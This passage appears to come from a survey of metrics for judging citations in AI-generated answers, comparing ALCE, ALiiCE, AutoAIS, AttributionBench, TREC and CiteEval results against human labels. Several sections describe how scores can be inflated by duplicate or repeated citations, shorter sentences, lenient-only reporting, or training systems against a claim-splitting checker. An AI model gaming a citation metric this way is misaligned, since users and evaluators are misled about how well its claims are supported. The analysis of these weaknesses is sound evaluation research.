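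Qian and colleagues say in their text that *C*′ must be insufficient, but their printed formula omits this requirement. Anyone who implements the formula as printed would accept unrelated pages, because a set that already supports the statement still supports it after an unrelated page is added.

The new definition still gives every citation equal weight, so adding duplicate sources still raises precision, and adding partial duplicates now does too. Suppose the answer also contains an unsupported statement with one citation. If the Harrison statement cites only A and B, precision is 2/3 (67%) under both definitions. Adding E lowers it to 25% under ALCE's definition but raises it to 75% under the new one.

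The definition of precision can change which model scores higher. On ASQA, Mistral-7B had higher precision than GPT-3.5 under ALCE's definition (57.8% against 51.9%) but lower precision under the new one (58.7% against 67.6%). Qian and colleagues report both versions because they think whether concise or comprehensive citation is better depends on the use.

Their figures need some caution because they don't fit the new definition as they describe it. Every citation that ALCE counts as precise also meets that definition, so the new precision should never be lower than ALCE's, but on WebGLM-QA it is lower in 10 of the 13 results. For Mistral-7B, it falls from 66.4% to 62.8%. The two sets of scores must differ in some other way, perhaps because the scoring program excluded the complete set of other citations when it looked for *C*′.

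### Scoring clauses instead of sentences

Writers often place citations in the middle of a sentence, directly after the fact they support. ALCE combines all the citations in a sentence, so their position doesn't affect the score. Suppose the Harrison sentence cites the album page after his date of birth and the birth page after the album's release date. Both citations are in the wrong place, but ALCE still gives the sentence 100% recall and precision, because the two pages together support it and neither does alone.

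*ALiiCE* (2024) introduces a metric that detects this error. It analyses the sentence's grammar to match each group of citation marks to its claim, then scores each claim against its own citations. In the paper's example, a sentence about cups made of glass or plastic is split into "Cups can be made of glass" and "Cups can be made of plastic". Under this metric, the misplaced Harrison citations would score 0.

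Scoring citations by claim instead of by sentence also prevents some false penalties. In one answer, a passage supported both claims in a sentence and a second passage supported only one of them. ALCE counted the second passage as redundant because the first supported the whole sentence, while ALiiCE counted it as evidence for the claim it supported.

For GPT-3.5's ASQA answers with citations inside sentences, ALCE gave a recall of 80.4% and a precision of 67.2%, while ALiiCE gave 75.4% and 74.2%. Three human annotators arrived at 77.0% and 75.2%. But there were only 71 such answers, and the annotators knew the project well and applied ALiiCE's own definitions. Their scores are good evidence that the program applies those definitions properly, but weaker evidence that the definitions are right.

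Scoring individual clauses creates a new way to inflate the score by repeating a citation. Suppose an answer has a supported sentence with three clauses and an unsupported sentence with one citation. If the supported sentence has a single citation at the end, averaging over the groups of citation marks gives a recall and precision of 50%. Repeating that citation after each clause counts as three successes instead of one and raises both scores to 75%.

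The annotators found this kind of repetition in a real answer. One sentence gave the date a film began shooting and the date it was released, and cited the same passage after each. Recall and precision were both perfect, but the annotators gave the sentence 0 for citation utility because the repeated citation didn't make it easier to read or check.

ALiiCE also scores how widely citation marks are spread within sentences, which encourages models to place them in more positions. On ASQA, LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.44 on this measure and GPT-3.5 scored 0.10. Yet annotators rated LLaMA-3-8B's citations inside sentences as less useful, with an average of 0.45 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for GPT-3.5.

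The next table applies the four definitions of precision to the examples above, assuming a perfect checker. For ALiiCE, precision is averaged over groups of citation marks, so uncited sentences don't count.

| Answer | ALCE | Qian and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | *ALiiCE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentence citing three copies of a page; unsupported sentence with one citation | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
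| Supported sentence with one citation; invented sentence with none | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Harrison sentence citing A, B and E at the end | 33% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Harrison sentence with A and B after the wrong clauses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues' definition handles the first three answers well, but it accepts a citation that supports any part of a sentence, provided the document doesn't contradict the rest. For example, "The Northfield Bridge is in California and cost $900 million" could cite five pages that support only the location. Its citation precision would be 100%, and its citation recall would also be 100% if no other retrieved page supported any part of the sentence. Only the separate AIS score, which requires support for every part, would be 0.

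## Partial support and overstated claims

A source often supports some aspects of a statement and omits or contradicts the others. Annotators in the 2023 audit of search engines labelled such citations as partial support. For example, one answer described Macquarie Island as the most humid place in Australia and placed it in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania, but the cited page confirmed only the humidity, not the location.

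AIS, the standard for human evaluation, requires full support. A yes-or-no checker that follows it must therefore mark the Macquarie Island statement "not supported", the same label it would give if the cited page were irrelevant.

Zhang and colleagues used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from the audit in their 2024 comparison of metrics. Annotators had labelled 52% of the pairs as full support, 11% as partial and 36% as none. Partial support can be far more common when systems cite short quotes instead of whole pages. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked fourteen language models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and instructed them to follow every claim with a word-for-word quote. Another prompted model judged how much of each claim the quotes supported. Claude Opus 5 backed 645 claims with accurate quotes, which fully supported 244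 of the claims, partially supported 399 and did not support 2.

### How a statement can go beyond its source

The first pair below comes from one of Claude Opus 5's clinical answers. The last is adapted from an example in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The other pairs are fictional.

| Form | Source | Statement | Yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
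| Missing detail | Doctors should tell patients about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. | Doctors should tell the patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the 12th week of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. | Not supported |
| Stronger quantifier | Most of the bridges that the city inspected need repairs. | All of the bridges that the city inspected need repairs. | Not supported |
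| Wider population | The vaccine is safe for adults under 65. | The vaccine is safe for adults. | Not supported |
| Cause in place of a correlation | Towns with more parks had lower rates of heart disease. | Building parks lowers a town's rate of heart disease. | Not supported |
| Inference from outside knowledge | England finished fourth at the 2018 World Cup. | England reached the quarter-finals of the 2018 World Cup. | Depends on whether the checker may assume how the tournament works |

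An answer can also strengthen a recommendation, such as by turning "should" into "must". Like a wrong quantifier, population or cause, this is harder to fix than an unsupported detail. Deleting "from the 12th week of pregnancy" leaves a supported statement, but someone has to reword the statement about bridges to weaken its claim. Checkers that rely on word overlap are also likely to accept such overstatements.

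Across the fourteen models in the clinical study, 3,145 claims had partial support or none. The judge classified 87% of these as added details, 9% as inflated strength and 4% as a wider population. It found only 12 claims that presented an association as a cause. Clinical guidelines consist largely of recommendations, so answers about observational research might well contain more of these causal errors. The judge may also have missed some overstatements, since automatic checkers have difficulty detecting when a hedge has been dropped.

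A claim that goes beyond its quote may still be supported by the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections Claude Opus 5 had read, looking for evidence missing from its quotes. The original quotes fully supported 37.1% of all Claude's claims, and the added evidence raised this to 85.1%. Many claims were therefore only partly supported because Claude had quoted too little, although a reader who saw only the original quotes still couldn't check them.

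Checking whether a source supports a claim often requires inference. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined 50 Wikipedia sentences with full or partial support from the web pages they cite. Of these, 68% required some inference and another 8% required background knowledge. In samples of the same size from FEVER and VitaminC, two of the datasets used to train ALCE's checker, only 24% of FEVER claims and 8% of VitaminC claims required inference, while 2% and 0% required background knowledge. The checker has therefore had little training in this kind of judgment.

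### Strict and lenient scores

A yes-or-no score has to count partially supported claims as either supported or unsupported. The clinical study reports the results both ways, as percentages of the claims that had accurate quotes.

| Model | Only full support counts | Partial support counts too |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.1 | 83.1 |
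| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8 | 99.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.8 | 99.4 |

GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 5 are practically tied under the lenient rule but 41 points apart under the strict one. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores higher than Claude Opus 5 under the strict rule but much lower under the lenient one. A developer who reported only the lenient score could therefore present a system as nearly perfect when the quotes didn't fully support most of its claims.

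With a prompted checker, the line between full and partial support depends on the wording of the prompt. One prompt in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) defines "fully supported" as a source supporting "most information in the statement", but also requires the statement to be almost identical to part of the source. The statement that all the inspected bridges need repairs could meet both conditions, because it differs from its source by one word. Anyone comparing two "full support" scores therefore needs to see the prompts used to produce them.

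### Seven metrics and three levels of support

In their 2024 comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested whether five entailment metrics and two similarity metrics, all automatic, can recognise partial support. The similarity metrics were BERTScore, which compares the meanings of the words in the statement and the source, and BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the statement given the source.

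The researchers ran three kinds of test. The first measured the correlation between a metric's scores and the human labels, after converting full, partial and no support into numbers. The second measured how well the metric separated two levels of support at a time. The third had the metric rank chunks of the cited pages, and gave the highest score for placing full support first, partial support next and irrelevant text last.

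| Metric | Type | Correlation | Full against none | Full against partial | Partial against none | Ranking, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS | Entailment | 0.604 | 92.65 | 82.31 | 74.21 | 0.846 |
| BERTScore | Similarity | 0.512 | 91.92 | 75.94 | 79.89 | 0.865 |
| AlignScore | Entailment | 0.551 | 90.97 | 81.41 | 70.53 | 0.842 |
| BARTScore | Similarity | 0.593 | 87.65 | 75.42 | 71.94 | 0.878 |
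| SummaC-Conv | Entailment | 0.565 | 85.32 | 78.74 | 62.57 | 0.772 |
| SummaC-ZS | Entailment | 0.326 | 78.37 | 72.96 | 58.12 | 0.729 |
| FactCC | Entailment | 0.108 | 68.77 | 62.58 | 56.81 | 0.648 |

The three separation columns show how often, as a percentage, a metric scores a randomly chosen example with more support above one with less. Random guessing would get 50%. AutoAIS is the best at separating full support from none, but it scores partially supported statements above unsupported ones only 74% of the time.

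BERTScore is better than AutoAIS at separating partial support from none, but worse at separating full support from partial. This is probably because similarity rises with any shared content, even if the source leaves out an important detail, whereas an entailment model is meant to test whether the source supports the whole statement. Similarity metrics also did best in the ranking test. No metric came first in every test. SummaC-Conv was mediocre at separating the labels but had the highest correlation when the researchers compared rank orders instead of raw scores (0.444, against 0.407 for AutoAIS).

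Labelling chunks instead of whole pages may have made full and partial support harder to tell apart. If a page's evidence for a statement was split across two chunks, each chunk could inherit the page's "full support" label while containing only part of the evidence.

Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*, ran a closely related comparison on the same data and examined individual errors. AutoAIS gave 0.0004 to a partly supported statement that combined a claim about love with one about being in love. It gave 0.52 to an unsupported statement that listed wrist splints, anti-inflammatory drugs and surgery as treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome. The cited page discussed treating the condition without surgery but did not mention splints. A cut-off of 0.5 would accept the unsupported statement and reject the partly supported one.

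These scores are the model's estimates of the probability that the source entails the whole statement, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the source supports half of the statement.

The same researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to rate support, once with scores of 0, 1 or 2 and once with any number from 0 to 1. These judges averaged 55.4 and 53.5 across the three separation tests, close to guessing. Newer models can do much better. In the clinical study, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.86 and 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That test was easier in some ways, because the judge read short quotes instead of chunks of web pages and both annotators had co-written the paper.

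### Labels for the kind and the amount of error

*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttrScore, whose labels describe the kind of error. A statement is attributable if the source fully supports it, extrapolatory if the source lacks enough information, and contradictory if the two conflict. CAQA, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, adds a label for partial support. WiCE has labels for full, partial and no support, but none for contradiction.

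The table applies the three sets of definitions to the statement "The Northfield Bridge is in California and cost $900 million".

| Cited source | AttrScore | CAQA | WiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places the bridge in California; gives no cost | Extrapolatory | Partially supportive | Partially supported |
| Places it in California; gives a cost of $700 million | Contradictory | Contradictory | Partially supported |
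| Describes an unrelated bridge | Extrapolatory | Irrelevant | Not supported |
| Places it in Oregon; gives a cost of $700 million | Contradictory | Contradictory | Not supported |

AttrScore gives the same label to a page with half the evidence and a page with none. WiCE labels those two differently, but it doesn't separate a claim that states a cost the page doesn't mention from a claim that states a cost the page contradicts, although the second is worse for the reader.

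The next table shows how well some models assigned the labels. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses cases or applies a label to the wrong ones. The "No relevant evidence" column gives scores for AttrScore's "extrapolatory" label and CAQA's "irrelevant" label.

| Test | Model | Full support | Partial support | Contradiction | No relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
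| AttrScore, answers from New Bing | GPT-4 | 87.3 | No such label | 45.0 | 89.6 |
| CAQA | GPT-4 | 77.1 | 45.6 | 74.5 | 47.3 |
| CAQA | GPT-4, with examples in the prompt | 79.4 | 52.0 | 72.8 | 65.3 |
| CAQA | Vicuna-13B, trained on CAQA | 94.2 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| ALCE answers with CAQA labels | Vicuna-13B, trained on CAQA | 54 | 24 | 30 | 34 |

On the New Bing answers, GPT-4 did worst on contradictions, which it most often labelled attributable. It accepted one answer that gave an average salary of $131,930 because the figure was close to the source's $132,147. Yue and colleagues traced 30.6% of GPT-4's errors to overlooking fine details such as numbers and dates. They also warn that GPT-4 powered New Bing, so the same model produced both the answers and the verdicts.

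To create CAQA's partly supportive citations, Hu and colleagues took the facts needed to answer a question from a database of linked facts, removed some of them, and had ChatGPT turn the rest into a citation. In one example, the question is who plays Patrick in the film "10 Things I Hate About You". The answer is Heath Ledger, but the citation only lists him among the film's stars. Models often labelled such citations as fully supportive, which Hu and colleagues attribute to keywords that the answer and citation share.

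After training, Vicuna-13B scored 92.3 on partial support in CAQA's generated examples, but only 24 on 215 ALCE examples that people had labelled with the same categories. Further training on a small number of ALCE examples raised the latter score to 36. Vicuna probably learned patterns specific to CAQA's generated citations, much as earlier NLI models learned patterns in crowd workers' writing. A high score on generated examples of partial support is therefore weak evidence that a checker will recognise it in real answers.

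In WiCE's development set, 54.7% of claims are partially supported, but this doesn't estimate the rate for Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues removed very simple claims and those that an entailment model classified as fully supported. They kept only 16.3% of the original collection. They also tested how accurately checkers could decide whether a claim was fully supported. The best checker, a three-billion-parameter model trained on WiCE and ANLI, was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 92.0% for people on a sample of 50 claims.

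### Splitting a statement into sub-claims

An evaluator can find the unsupported part of a statement by dividing it into smaller claims and checking each one. For their Claim-Split method, Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 six worked examples and asked it to segment a sentence into individual facts, which produced an average of three sub-claims per sentence in WiCE. A sentence is fully supported if all its sub-claims are fully supported, unsupported if none has any support, and partially supported otherwise.

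Splitting also helped yes-or-no checkers. With the smaller of two models trained on ANLI, the chance of ranking a supported claim above an unsupported one rose from 79.2% to 83.3% on WiCE and from 80.2% to 87.2% on long claims from VitaminC. The larger model gained less on both and fell slightly on long PAWS sentences, from 89.5% to 88.8%.

A metric needs a rule for combining the checker's verdicts on the sub-claims. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The Northfield Bridge, a suspension bridge in California, opened in 1932 and can carry 40-tonne trucks." The cited page confirms the first three details but gives a weight limit of 14 tonnes.

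| Sub-claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Northfield Bridge is a suspension bridge. | 1 |
| The Northfield Bridge is in California. | 1 |
| The Northfield Bridge opened in 1932. | 1 |
| The Northfield Bridge can carry 40-tonne trucks. | 0 |

The sentence scores 0 under an all-or-nothing rule and 75% under an averaged rule. The false weight limit is the one detail that could get a truck driver killed, yet the average counts it the same as the type of bridge. On its own, the claim about trucks would score 0 under either rule. As with filler sentences, every extra trivial fact would raise the average without reducing the danger to the driver.

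The all-or-nothing rule is harsh in other cases. If only the year were unsupported, the sentence would still score 0, the same as a complete invention. A system can also avoid the rule by writing shorter sentences. Under ALCE, splitting the four sub-claims into separate sentences with the same citation raises recall from 0 to 75% without changing the content.

For checkers that return probabilities, Kamoi and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the sub-claim probabilities as a compromise, because taking the lowest one made the result too sensitive to mistakes by the checker or the splitting model. The harmonic mean is still pulled down by low values much more than an ordinary average is. The table compares the rules on invented probabilities for a sentence with four sub-claims.

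| Rule | One false sub-claim: 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.02 | All true, one misjudged: 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary average | 0.74 | 0.81 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, only the harmonic mean classifies both cases correctly. But if the checker gave the false weight limit a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.02, that sentence would also pass under the harmonic mean.

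An averaged score also depends heavily on the checker. Hu and colleagues took 200 partly supported answers from CAQA and calculated the average share of their sub-claims that the citations supported. The average was 58% when human annotators did the checking, but 84% with GPT-4, 93% with GPT-3.5, and 44% with the entailment model behind AutoAIS.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares judges that split an answer into claims with judges that rate it as a whole. In one of its prompts, the model lists the supported and unsupported claims, then gives a verdict of "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported" for the whole answer. The prompt has no formula for getting from the list to the verdict, so the model can treat a wrong weight limit as more serious than a wrong year, but nobody can calculate the verdict from the list.

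### Qualifiers lost in the split

Splitting a sentence works best when the unsupported part is a separate detail. Quantifiers, hedges and causal links affect how the other parts of the sentence fit together, and a careless split can remove them.

| Source | Statement | Sub-claims after a careless split | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug reduced seizures in most patients over 65. | The drug reduced seizures in all patients over 65. | The drug reduced seizures. The patients were over 65. | Both pass; "all" has disappeared |
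| The council closed the bridge to save money. Inspectors later found cracks. | The council closed the bridge because inspectors had found cracks. | The council closed the bridge. Inspectors found cracks. | Both pass; "because" has disappeared |
| The drug may reduce seizures in children. | The drug may reduce seizures in children. | The drug reduces seizures in children. | The sub-claim fails; "may" has disappeared |

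The first two statements get full marks under both the averaged and the all-or-nothing rule, although the source supports neither statement. In the third case, the answer loses marks for a hedge it copied correctly.

Kamoi and colleagues had crowd workers check how the 2022 version of GPT-3.5 had split 700 Wikipedia claims into sub-claims. The sub-claims covered all the information in 92.3% of the claims, and 97.7% of the sub-claims were faithful to the original sentence. About a third of the errors were fairly trivial, such as ignoring text in parentheses. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

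However, those error rates come from sentences that nobody wrote to raise a score. If a developer selects answers or trains a model using a checker that splits sentences into sub-claims, overstatements that disappear in the split will score better than errors that remain, so these losses could become more frequent. Checking the original sentence as well as its sub-claims would expose some of them, because if the sentence fails but every sub-claim passes, the split may have dropped a qualifier.

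## How far automatic scores agree with human judgments

An automatic score can agree with human judgments by ranking systems in the same order, giving each system about the same average, or giving the same verdict on each statement. Rankings and averages can agree closely even when many individual verdicts are wrong, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out.

Suppose a checker accepts 80% of supported statements and 30% of unsupported ones, and three systems write 100 statements each.

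| System | Supported, according to people | Accepted by the checker | Statements with the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 78 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 76 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 74 |

The ranking is correct and B's score is exactly right, but the checker misjudges 24 of B's statements, wrongly accepting 12 and wrongly rejecting 12. A program that ignored the sources and accepted 60 of B's statements at random would also get B's score right, though it would match people's verdicts only about 52% of the time.

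Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to allow for such lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For system B it is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

### ALCE's human study

Gao and colleagues hired annotators to judge answers to 100 questions each from ASQA and ELI5. The answers came from ChatGPT, from a version of ChatGPT that kept whichever of four answers had the highest automatic recall score, and from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. For recall, annotators decided whether a statement's citations together fully supported it. For precision, they judged each citation separately, and a citation counted if it at least partly supported a statement that had passed on recall.

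| Dataset and system | Human recall | ALCE recall | Human precision | ALCE precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 74.4 |
| ASQA, Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| ELI5, ChatGPT | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.4 | 50.4 |
| ELI5, Vicuna-13B | 13.4 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 18.1 |

The automatic scores are all within 2.2 points of the human ones, and the three systems come in the same order on both datasets. The ranking was an easy test, though, because with only three systems a random guess at their order would be right one time in six, and even the closest two were 4.6 points apart on human recall.

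ALCE matched the annotators on 85.1% of individual recall judgments (kappa 0.698) and 77.6% of individual precision judgments (kappa 0.525). It flagged 82.3% of the statements whose citations people found insufficient and passed the other 17.7%. People agreed with 84.2% of its "insufficient" labels. It also flagged 75.6% of the citations people found irrelevant, but people agreed with only 66.1% of its "irrelevant" labels.

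The recall figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened to every 1,000 statements.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find the citations sufficient | 481 | 69 | 550 |
| People find them insufficient | 80 | 370 | 450 |
| Total | 561 | 439 | 1,000 |

The checker's verdicts differ from human judgments on 149 statements, yet its recall of 56.1% is only 1.1 points above the recall calculated from human judgments, because the 69 false rejections offset most of the 80 false acceptances. This balance doesn't help someone relying on a single verdict, since people found the citations insufficient for about one in seven of the statements the checker accepted.

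### Forty-five systems at TREC

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison of human judges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, covering answers from 45 systems to questions on 36 topics. TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each judge saw a sentence and the first passage it cited, then chose full, partial or no support, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0 in a system's score.

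The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare how the human judges and GPT-4o ranked the systems. Tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was above 0.79 in every comparison, so the rankings agreed on the order of roughly nine in ten pairs.

The averages and single labels agreed less well. On 22 of the topics, people judged 6,742 sentence-passage pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

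| Judge | Full support | Partial support | No support | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.8% | 24.5% | 34.7% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 35.9% | 18.0% | 64.1% |

GPT-4o's average score from these labels is 11 points higher than the human judge's. The two chose the same label for only 56% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.33. Most disagreements involved partial support. In 15.1% of all pairs, GPT-4o found partial support where the human judge found none. But GPT-4o also gave "full support" to about 27% of the pairs that the human judge had rated lower, and all of these would be false acceptances under a strict citation score.

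On the other 14 topics, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and exact agreement rose to 72%. Agreement may have risen only because people tend to accept a label they have already seen. The topics also differed, so the increase is weak evidence that the labels became more accurate.

TREC continued to check sentences against their citations in 2025. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, with 105 requests of several sentences each and more than 150 submissions. It lists kappa among its measures of agreement between automatic and human labels.

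Raw agreement isn't enough to judge an automatic score, because some of it can arise by chance. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) tests a language-model judge on systems that help readers assess the trustworthiness of news. The judge matched human labels 86.7% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.50. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement, because some labels were far more common than others. The judge was marking answers against a rubric, not checking citations, but chance agreement is also high for citations when nearly all of them are good.

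### AttributionBench

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven sets of human attribution labels into one test of single verdicts. It reduces every label to "attributable" or "not attributable", counting partial support as "not attributable", and balances the two classes, so guessing scores about 50. The first four sets below are in-domain, meaning they also supply the 13,322 training examples. The last three are out-of-domain and appear only in the test.

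| Collection | Contents | TRUE | GPT-4, asked to explain | TRUE, trained on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | Experts' questions from 32 fields | 54.5 | 59.2 | 57.1 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | The 2023 audit of search engines | 68.5 | 71.7 | 81.8 |
| AttributedQA | Short factual answers | 85.2 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| LFQA | Long answers to ELI5 questions | 80.4 | 80.2 | 86.3 |
| BEGIN | Dialogue based on background texts | 86.4 | 77.5 | 91.5 |
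| AttrEval-GenSearch | New Bing answers | 76.4 | 83.3 | 81.4 |
| HAGRID | GPT-3.5 answers | 78.6 | 75.9 | 77.3 |

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Without training on the benchmark, the best model was FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, which averaged 73.6 in-domain and 81.3 out-of-domain. Training on it raised the best averages to 78.5 and 84.2. Larger models did not always do better. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 77.7 and 81.9, below much smaller models on both splits.

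The out-of-domain averages are higher mainly because the difficult ExpertQA questions are in the in-domain group, so the higher averages don't show that the checkers handle unfamiliar material well. The published out-of-domain results for two of the smaller models are identical before and after training, which is probably a copying mistake.

On AttributedQA, TRUE wrongly accepts 7.8% of all examples and wrongly rejects 7.0%, so its errors almost cancel out. This helps explain how Bohnet and colleagues, whose study supplied the dataset's labels, could find a correlation of 0.96 across systems and still warn against relying on individual verdicts.

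On ExpertQA, the checkers' errors don't cancel out. Experts judged half of the examples attributable, so a perfect checker would report 50%. TRUE would report 40.5%, because it rejects too many claims. GPT-4, when not asked for an explanation, would report 74.8%, because it accepts nearly two thirds of the unsupported claims. These two scores for the same answers differ by 34 points, and neither is close to the experts' 50%.

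Li and colleagues tried several prompts to improve GPT-3.5's verdicts, including one with an instruction to check every factual detail, but the gains were small. The stricter instructions mostly replaced false acceptances with false rejections, which changes the average score without making the verdicts much more reliable.

The researchers also examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors by hand. About 66% came from mishandling details. In one, the source describes a party leader who fell out of favour with the regime, and the model marked the claim that he had become a traitor as supported. Among the detail errors where the model wrongly accepted a claim, it had overlooked part of the claim in 43% of cases and drawn an unjustified inference in 41%. When it wrongly rejected a claim, it had usually misread the evidence or missed an inference that a person would find easy.

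Another 26.8% of the errors arose because annotators and the model had different information. Annotators had often seen the whole web page and earlier parts of the answer, while the model received only an extract. If the extract left out the sentence supporting a claim, rejecting that claim doesn't show that the model judges support poorly.

The sample behind these percentages has similar numbers of errors from each collection, so it doesn't represent the errors a typical user would meet. The models are also old. The prompted judge in the 2026 clinical study agreed much more closely with that study's annotators, although the quotes it judged were short.

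### Experts judging answers to their own questions

Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) built *ExpertQA*, the hardest collection in AttributionBench. They recruited people with formal education and at least three years' work experience in a field to write questions from that field and judge the answers. The dataset has 2,177 questions, with answers from six systems, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat. The experts judged whether the evidence supported each claim, and separately whether the claim was correct, relevant and in need of a citation.

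The researchers then ran AutoAIS on the claims. If the evidence was too long for the entailment model, they split it into sentences and used the two with the highest entailment scores. AutoAIS had high precision but low recall against the experts' labels. Most of the claims it accepted were supported, but it missed many other supported claims. Two sentences may often be too little to support an answer to a technical question, since the researchers had asked for questions that no single web page might answer completely.

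A checker's precision can be higher just because the systems it judges support more of their claims, so high precision here doesn't necessarily mean that the checker is good at rejecting unsupported ones. On AttributionBench's balanced version of ExpertQA, TRUE accepts 45% of supported claims and 36% of unsupported ones, so only 56% of the claims it accepts have support. If 70% of the claims were supported, the same rates would give a precision of 75%.

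The experts also rated 30–40% of the claims as less than very relevant, including some that merely repeated the question or stated simple facts.

### CiteEval's case against checking support alone

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that an entailment checker sees too little to judge a citation. It receives the cited passages but not the question, the rest of the answer or the passages the system could have cited instead. They give three main reasons why this matters:

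- A citation may support a statement when a much better source was available. In their example, a science-fiction script supports a statement about inertia, but a physics book would be more credible and informative.
- Some statements don't need a citation. One may repeat the user's question, and another may draw a conclusion from earlier sentences, such as how many calories remain in an Oreo without its filling.
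- A yes-or-no verdict treats very different faults alike. A missing source is usually worse than a redundant one.

The test used 1,200 answers from four language models. Annotators decided where each statement came from, then proposed changes to its citations, and then rated the citations from 1 to 5. They traced 87% of statements to the retrieved passages. They did not rate citations for the other 13%, which came from the question, earlier statements or the model's own knowledge.

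CiteEval-Auto, their automatic metric, follows similar steps with GPT-4o. It combines the model's ratings with penalties for each kind of proposed change. The researchers estimated these penalties from human ratings. The next table shows each metric's correlation with human ratings on 1,000 answers. LQAC resembles ALCE's metric but uses GPT-4o as the checker.

| Metric | Single statements | Whole answers |
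|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| AttrScore labels from GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.221 |
| LQAC recall | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval-Auto | 0.731 | 0.668 |

AutoAIS does even worse on whole answers than on single statements. A short answer has too few statements for averaging to cancel much random error, and averaging doesn't cancel systematic errors. A stronger model alone isn't enough to ensure agreement with human judgments, since the other three metrics all use GPT-4o and get very different results.

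The comparison favours CiteEval-Auto in that its criteria match the annotators' guidelines, which covered redundancy, credibility and better sources. AutoAIS is meant to measure only support, and ALCE deliberately permits redundant citations. A low correlation with these ratings shows that support is an incomplete measure of citation quality, but not that AutoAIS is equally bad at judging support. The ratings also varied little, with 62% at the top of the scale, which tends to lower correlations.

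In AttributionBench, Li and colleagues found that also giving GPT-3.5 the question or the full answer did not improve its verdicts, partly because it rejected supported claims that failed to answer the question. CiteEval-Auto uses context in a separate step to decide which statements should have citations. When Xu and colleagues removed that step, its scores correlated substantially less with human judgments. Context therefore seems useful for deciding what to score, but it can lead a weaker model to reject a statement for not answering the question, even when the source supports it.

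### How often people agree, and when they are wrong

Human labels contain errors too, which limits how accurate any checker can appear when measured against them. In the 2023 audit of search engines, pairs of annotators agreed on more than 82% of judgments. Malaviya and colleagues checked experts' labels in two fields they knew well and, for most types of label, agreed with more than 85% of them. CiteEval's annotators agreed on their ratings at 0.774, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

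Suppose that every yes-or-no judgment has a right answer and that each annotator independently gets a share *e* of them wrong. Two annotators then agree with probability

(1 − *e*)² + *e*²

An agreement of 82% implies that the annotator error rate, *e*, is 10%. A perfect checker would then match a single annotator only 90% of the time, so ALCE's 85.1% would be close to the best possible result. Using several annotators raises this limit. If their errors were independent, a majority of five with the same error rate would be wrong less than 1% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because the same ambiguous sentences confuse several people.

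To check who was wrong, Thakur and colleagues asked another person to label from scratch 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the NIST judge had disagreed. On the topics where the NIST judges had worked without help, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge 31% of the time. If all the new labels were correct, and all the labels on which GPT-4o and the NIST judge had agreed were correct too, GPT-4o would have been right about 78% of the time overall and the NIST judges about 70%.

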